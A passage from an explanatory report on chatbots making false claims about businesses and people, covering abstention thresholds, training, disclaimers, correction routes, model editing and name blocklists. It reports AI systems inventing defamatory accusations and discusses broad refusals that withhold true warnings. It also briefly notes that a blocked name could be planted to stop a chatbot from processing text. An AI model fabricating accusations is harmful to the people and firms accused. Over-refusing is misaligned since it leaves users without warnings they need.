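Models also tend to answer when they are fairly unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in 1,000 trials, Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when its confidence was lower, but usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, a threshold that low would make sense only if a wrong answer did less than two-thirds as much harm as a right one did good. When its instructions set a higher threshold, the model abstained more.

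### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain with reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's replies and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. A common scheme uses the same kind of scoring as the tests above, with a penalty of *λ* points for a wrong answer. The model then does best by answering only when

*p* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

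According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL sets the penalty *λ* to 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 95% would require a *λ* of 19. Each fixed penalty produces only one threshold, so another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each. The paper's own method, RLEC, trains a model to follow a target that the developer can vary, so one model could use 50% for founding dates and 95% for accusations. The paper reports that RLEC largely preserves the model's general abilities.

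Training of this kind usually needs an answer key. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* uses the model's own confidence instead. The researchers measured that confidence once for each training question, then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the low-confidence questions and to keep its original answers to the rest. However, this method would also teach a model to keep any error it makes confidently.

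*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a grader may mark a valid answer wrong because the answer key doesn't list it. If the key listed only a firm's registered name, a model that gave its trading name would lose points and might learn to abstain on a question it had answered correctly.

The benefits of abstaining can be large compared with the loss of correct answers. TruthRL's developers reported that it reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2025 blog post on why models hallucinate compared two of its small models on SimpleQA:

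| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave two fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the older one, but also 49 fewer wrong ones. The models differ in other ways, so abstention training may not explain the whole change.

Further caution can reduce the number of correct answers more sharply. Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered ten fewer questions in every hundred than the less cautious Gemini 4 Carbon. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" lets developers directly control this trade-off. Its experiments included maths problems, which have one checkable answer. It is less clear how well such training carries over to a loaded question about a plumber, whose answer may contain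 a dozen claims.

Abstaining can also lose a business customers. Suppose someone asks which nearby bakeries sell gluten-free bread, and the chatbot has information about a national chain but not about Tern Street, a local bakery. If it replies that it isn't sure about Tern Street, the customer will probably go to the chain. Jung and Gonen's finding that models cautious about fake names also abstain more on real ones suggests that little-known firms would lose the most customers this way. These firms would also benefit most from fewer invented claims, so a developer should require high confidence for damaging claims and less for ordinary details.

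### Four ways to answer "Is this firm a scam?"

Suppose a homeowner asks whether Quillfeather Plumbing is a scam. The chatbot could refuse to discuss it, hedge, report only what reliable sources support, or explain how to check. Each policy affects honest and dishonest firms differently:

| Policy | The user | An honest firm | A dishonest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Learns nothing | Avoids a false accusation, but gets no credit for a clean record | Avoids a true one |
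| Hedge | Gets a vague impression | Comes under suspicion that it can't easily rebut | Loses some customers but can dismiss the doubts as rumour |
| Report sourced claims | Gets a warning if someone has documented the problem | Is fairly safe, unless a source is wrong or about another firm | Has to face its record, if it has one |
| Explain how to check | Can find out, with some effort | Benefits when customers look up its record | Loses only the careful customers |

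A chatbot's refusal to discuss a business can look like an accusation. If a chatbot discussed most plumbers but declined to discuss those with bad press, users would soon take a refusal as a warning. A firm that the chatbot had confused with a fraudulent one would then lose customers, even though the chatbot had made no claim about it.

Hedging is useful when it describes the evidence accurately, as in "one customer wrote in May that the firm kept a deposit", but harmful when it only softens an unsupported claim. "Some people have raised concerns about Quillfeather Plumbing" contains nothing specific that the homeowner could check or the plumber could deny, and it could be true of almost any business.

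Telling people how to check a business is safest for the firm, but many won't do it. If one homeowner in five looks up the licence, the other four get no protection from a fraud that a court has already documented.

The best answer would usually combine the last two policies. A chatbot might say that the state register lists Quillfeather's licence as active, that it found no disciplinary action there, and that two reviewers complained about late arrivals. It could then advise the homeowner to ask for proof of insurance and avoid paying in full upfront. It should not conclude that the firm is honest, because a new fraudulent firm would not have a disciplinary record yet.

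### What broad refusals would hide

A chatbot that refuses every question about wrongdoing makes a plumber with three fraud judgments look the same as one with a clean record. A developer worried about lawsuits might still prefer that policy. Blocking a name altogether, as OpenAI has done for a few people, goes further.

Honest firms would suffer too. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay full price for any, and owners of good cars stop selling. Homeowners who can't tell which plumbers are dishonest may likewise avoid every firm they haven't heard of, which would especially hurt honest new ones.

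Requiring more confidence for more serious claims would hide far fewer true warnings than refusing to make any accusation. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 accusations. Official records support 60, all of which are true. The other 40 are based on weak evidence, and 15 of those are true. Refusing to make any accusation would block the 25 false ones but also hide 75 true ones. A 95% confidence threshold that let through the 60 documented accusations would block the same 25 and hide only 15 true ones.

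That is still a loss, because the 15 might include the newest frauds, where victims have complained but no court has heard a case. A chatbot could reduce that loss by making a weaker claim. It may be far from certain that a firm steals deposits but almost certain that six customers have posted complaints about missing deposits, so the second claim can pass the threshold when the first can't. But the weaker claim would still mislead people if a rival wrote all six complaints.

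The example also assumes that the system can distinguish strong evidence from weak. If it relied only on the model's confidence, a 95% threshold would withhold most true warnings, making it close to a blanket refusal. The advantage of severity-based thresholds therefore depends on whether the chatbot can find and match official records, and on how complete those records are.

### What developers ask of their models

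Developers publish documents that describe how their models should handle uncertainty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to express uncertainty whenever that would or should change what the user does, and to consider both how unsure they were and "the potential consequences to the user" of a wrong answer. This instruction counts *u* in the formula but leaves out *t*. Elsewhere, the document did list damaging errors about a person among the risks of OpenAI's models, and noted that social media could amplify them.

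The 2025 Spec also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it isn't enough to set a threshold for answering, which also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

One example in the Spec comes close to the policy of reporting sourced claims. A user asks why Acme Company wants to buy XYZ Corporation. OpenAI approved a reply that attributed the reasons to reports and added that neither company had confirmed anything. It rejected a reply that stated Acme's motives as fact and another that only called everything speculation. But the approved reply also guessed at what else Acme might want, which would be much riskier if the question were about fraud.

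The Spec's advice on uncertainty was only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, so the context of a conversation could override it. A user who asked for blunt answers could therefore have removed a caveat that protected someone else.

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October that organises the guidance around five values.

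Three of these values could help third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care means attending to the circumstances of "those affected". A business that a chatbot falsely accuses is among those affected, so this wording is a better basis for counting *t* than the 2025 advice on uncertainty.

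The revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves models without guidance on difficult cases. A question about a contractor with one bad press report and no convictions would be a difficult case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

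Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deals with third parties more directly. It compares the company's model, Claude, to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked. By that standard, volunteering a false accusation against a bakery to someone who asked for its opening hours would be worse than making the same accusation in reply to a question about fines.

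Under the constitution, Claude should also convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy count as a breach of honesty. The constitution forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so a chatbot that followed it wouldn't mention complaints about "a bakery of that name" without explaining that they might concern a different bakery. A summary on another website, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, quotes the document as treating excessive caution as just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

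Commercial pressure also pushes developers away from caution. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, to reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats. Those users were probably right that many caveats were useless, but user feedback will rarely include a business's complaint about a missing caveat.

### Do general disclaimers change what people believe?

Many chatbots show a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is easy to add and never interrupts an answer, but there is little evidence that it makes people doubt a particular answer. Courts have disagreed about how much it should excuse.

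In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated paragraphs of advice under different disclaimer conditions. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, and ratings of how likely the information was to be correct averaged 4.04. Ratings were generally high whatever the disclaimer. When participants rated how much the disclaimers had influenced them, the average was 3.25, with wide variation. People may therefore believe that a disclaimer has made them careful while still trusting the text.

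Earlier research on disclaimers is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reviews some studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious and less likely to over-rely on AI, and others in which they had little effect, especially on people with more AI experience. None of this evidence concerns accusations against businesses, where readers may be quicker to act on a warning about a firm because choosing another is easy.

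Even a disclaimer that worked would help the bakery only a little. If a notice reduced the share of readers who believed the fine the chatbot invented from 50% to 40%, the bakery's yearly loss would fall from $1,500 to $1,200. The notice would also make readers doubt true warnings, because it appears under every answer and doesn't show which ones are wrong.

A specific note beside the claim, such as "the city's records show no such fine", would be far more informative than a general one. But a chatbot able to write that note has already checked the records, so it could leave out the fine instead.

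## What happens when a business or person asks for a correction?

Suppose the owner of Tern Street Bakery finds the invented fine in a chatbot's answer and asks the operator to correct it. The possible fixes reach different things and can fail in different ways:

| Change | What it affects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one summary | That text only | The system writes the claim again |
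| Correct a web page | Every chatbot that retrieves the page | No page made the claim in the first place |
| Filter out one claim | Answers in one product | A reworded version gets past the filter |
| Block a name | Answers in one product | True information disappears too, also for people with the same name |
| Edit the model | One version of the model | The edit fails for other wordings or wears off |
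| Retrain the model | Later versions | It takes a long time, and the new model may guess again |

### Why a removed claim can come back

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is often no stored text to delete. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child molester and a fraudster who preyed on widows. He had covered these crimes, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Microsoft removed the false answers, but the broadcaster SWR reported that they reappeared after a few days. The Munich publishers also saw a similar Overview after complaining to Google.

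Google wrote in 2024 that it works on updates that improve AI Overviews for many searches at once, rather than fixing them one search at a time, according to Search Engine Land. This makes sense technically, because fixing the answer to the search "Tern Street Bakery fine" would not fix the answer to "Has Tern Street Bakery broken any rules?" But the bakery can't know when a general update will fix its problem.

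Correcting a web page lasts longer than correcting a single chatbot, and it helps with every chatbot that reads the page. If a newspaper adds to an old article that the city closed its investigation, chatbots can include that in later answers. Correcting a page doesn't help when the chatbot made the claim up, as Wolf River Electric alleges Google's system did.

Web search can also hide an error without removing its cause. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT later stopped telling the story, which the Austrian privacy group noyb attributes to the chatbot's new access to web search. Holmen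 and noyb still fear that the false information remains inside the model, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

It's also possible that the model never stored anything false about Holmen and invented the murders because it had almost no information about him. In that case, deleting his name from the training data wouldn't help, and could even make the model more likely to guess.

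OpenAI says it can't currently make a model unlearn one person's data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), written with three provincial regulators, gives the company's explanation that the model keeps no separate copy of its training data. OpenAI instead masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in the text it uses to train later models.

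### Do edits to a model survive rewording?

Researchers have developed ways to replace a single fact in a model by changing a small part of it. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) lists the usual tests, which check whether the model gives the new answer to a direct question, whether it still does when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

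A correction that works for one wording of a prompt may fail for another. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL, a small and now very old model. Carefully limited retraining worked for 99% of the original wordings but only 49% of the reworded ones. Their own method, ROME, worked for 100% and 96%. The test was lenient because an edit passed if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if a third answer was the most likely.

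*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that its editing method is more than 80% accurate on facts written as ordinary text. Earlier methods were built for short, structured facts and handled ordinary text badly. This is good progress, but a business wouldn't be satisfied if a correction failed in almost one case out of five.

An edit also has to hold up when a user disputes it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes tests in which the user rejects the corrected answer, insists on the old one and tells the model to think again. Someone who has heard a rumour about the bakery might do the same.

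Even a successful edit may not last. Later edits can partly overwrite it, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examines how further training can weaken it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that editing methods may encourage shortcuts like those attackers use to fool a model, because they try to change an answer while altering the model as little as possible. The model would then answer the test question correctly, but the correction wouldn't carry over to related questions.

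These experiments mostly replace one definite answer with another. An invented fine may be harder to edit, because a model that gives $500 in one answer and $5,000 in the next has no single answer to replace. Edits are also lost when a company retires the model. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-4 in 2025 and didn't build its current models on them, so any corrections it made inside those two are gone. A company can keep using a filter that sits outside the model when it switches to a new one.

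### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT ended the chat if their message contained "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. TechSpot lists three more names, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal.

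A hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before the user could see it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, so the model itself wasn't declining to answer. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, said in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter dates to April 2023, after Hood's complaint. Willison (2024) points out that the block worked only in OpenAI's own ChatGPT apps. Other companies' products that used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still produce the names, and presumably the false claims.

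OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days and told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Techdirt had suggested that the block stemmed from a mix-up on terrorist watch lists between a theatre historian and a militant who used his name. The block affected every David Mayer. ChatGPT couldn't sort a class list that included one or recommend a plumber with that name. Particle News also mentions the concern that someone could plant a blocked name in a text to stop ChatGPT from processing it.

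Blocking the name would be a bad remedy for Tern Street Bakery. It would remove the invented fine, but also the bakery's address, opening hours and any recommendation of its bread. It would also block information about the bakery of the same name in the other city.

OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it can now block one detail about a public figure and leave the rest. After a correction request, it can also steer the model towards searching the web when someone asks about that person. The regulators accepted these measures as adequate, largely based on OpenAI's own description of them. OpenAI may still block whole names, because the report describes a blocklist as the fallback when the company can't correct an error.

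The regulators also found that OpenAI acts on a complaint only if it can verify that the information relates to the person who complained, which it often can't do for someone with a common name. People who share a name with someone else are therefore among the least likely to get a correction, although they are the most likely to need one.

### Where to send a complaint

The routes differ mainly in whether a company can use them:

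| Operator | Main route | Open to businesses? | Stated response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Legal removal form | Yes | "As soon as we can" |
| OpenAI | Form for removing personal data | No | None on its help page |
| Anthropic | Privacy request | No | Depends on privacy law |
| Microsoft | Bing feedback and concern forms | Yes | None on its help page |

Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons* asks for the exact web address of the content and a separate notice for each product. These requirements suit a web page better than an AI Overview, which may change from one search to the next. Users can also mark an Overview as bad and report a problem, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says only that feedback helps improve the feature. Google warns that a report under its product policies doesn't serve as legal notice. A business that may later need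 to prove Google knew about an error, as Starbuck and Keene are trying to do, should therefore use the legal form.

OpenAI accepts removal requests from people without an account, but asks for proof of identity, detailed reasons and links to the chats, according to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. The bakery's owner may have no link if she heard about the claim from a customer. OpenAI weighs privacy against the public interest, including whether the information helps people judge a professional's services. It also says it can't investigate disputed facts, so a court decision or an official record will help more than a denial. The owner could make such a request if ChatGPT called her a fraudster, but not if it gave the wrong opening hours for her shop.

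Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy let people request corrections to false personal data in its model's answers. The company promised to make a reasonable effort but warned that a correction might not be technically feasible.

Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing* directs people who find factual errors to a feedback link and warns that reporting a concern doesn't guarantee removal. Harwood (2026) complained on Microsoft's forum that Copilot was telling buyers a house was off the market when it was for sale, and that nobody on the support chat could help. A moderator replied with advice. Millsaps (2026) asked on the same forum how to correct an AI answer that gave her business's phone number as that of an organisation in another state. An automated reply said that no process for this had been found.

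No operator appears to publish how many false claims about third parties it corrects or how long this takes. Microsoft reports a median of nine hours to resolve 31 orders about illegal content on Bing, but these came from EU authorities and mostly concerned prohibited products. Privacy laws set some deadlines for responding to a request, though the response may be a refusal. EU law generally gives a company one month, with a possible extension of two months, and California law gives 45 days, according to ConductAtlas.

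### A right to accuracy that companies don't have

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections to data about themselves. Its preamble expressly excludes data about companies, such as their names and contact details. An incorporated bakery therefore has no right to correction under the GDPR, but its owner does if a chatbot makes a false claim about her.

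In 2024 noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had refused to correct the date, arguing that its only option was to filter out all information about the person. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator tried to arrange a settlement and said it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base.

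noyb (2025) filed Holmen's complaint with the Norwegian regulator that March, relying on the same accuracy rule. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's regulator has taken the lead on this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing.

An earlier Irish case shows how little a person may learn about their data. In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used for training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had no index of people in its training data. It searched for the person's email address, found nothing and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The regulator treated the dispute as settled when the person didn't write back. The final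 record came 19 months after the complaint.

European regulators have criticised ChatGPT's inaccuracy more than they have penalised it. Their joint taskforce on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's warnings to users were useful but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including a breach of that rule, according to Chiara (2025). A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The court had not yet published its reasons when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared, so it was unclear whether the judges rejected the findings or only the fine. By then, no other European regulator had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

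In May 2026, Canada's regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people an adequate way to correct information about themselves when it ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal commissioner considered the problem conditionally resolved because of the newer measures. Canadian privacy law also protects individuals, not businesses, so the finding gives the bakery no right to a correction either.

### What a workable process would need

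A useful complaint form would ask for the product, the date, the exact question, the answer and any record that contradicts it. It would also accept a company's registration number, to help distinguish businesses with the same name. The operator should then repeat the question many times, which it can do automatically at little cost.

The operator should test the fix in the same way. Suppose it writes ten versions of the question, including "Why did the city fine Tern Street Bakery?", and asks each one 300 times. If the accusation never appears, its rate for each version is probably below 1%. The operator should run some tests with search switched off and some in which the user insists the fine is real. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

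A month is too long to wait for an answer about a serious accusation. Wolf River Electric says it lost several large jobs within nine days. An operator could check within two days whether any source supports the accusation, withhold it if none does, and take longer to resolve disputes about whether a source is right.

Fast removal would also attract dishonest requests. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes reputation-management firms that used fraudulently obtained or forged court orders to make Google remove criticism of their clients. Even honest complaints can overwhelm a reviewer. Google's *EU DSA Report* counts 215,379 defamation notices about Google Maps content in the EU over less than six months spanning 2023 and 2024. Chatbots also make complaints easier to write. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts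 to the Irish regulator rose by 45% in 2025, largely because people used language models to draft complaints.

The best protection against misuse is to judge a correction request by the evidence for the disputed claim, not by who is complaining. If no source supports an accusation against a plumber, the chatbot's operator can remove it even if he is dishonest, because the removal hides no evidence against him. If a court record supports the accusation, the plumber should have to show that the record is wrong, out of date or about someone else. The operator should also remove only the disputed claim, so that one successful complaint doesn't erase the rest of his history.

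Outsiders need some way to spot abuse of the correction process. Google may send copies of the legal notices it receives to Lumen, a public database run from Harvard, with contact details removed, according to its *Report content for legal reasons*. A link to the notice may appear in place of the removed content, according to Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders*. But when a chatbot leaves out a claim, nobody can see that anything is missing. The chatbot's operator could publish a notice whenever it suppresses a claim that a real source supports, and let the source's publisher appeal. For invented claims, it should publish only totals, because a chatbot could find a public entry such as "fraud accusation against Tern Street Bakery removed" and repeat the accusation.
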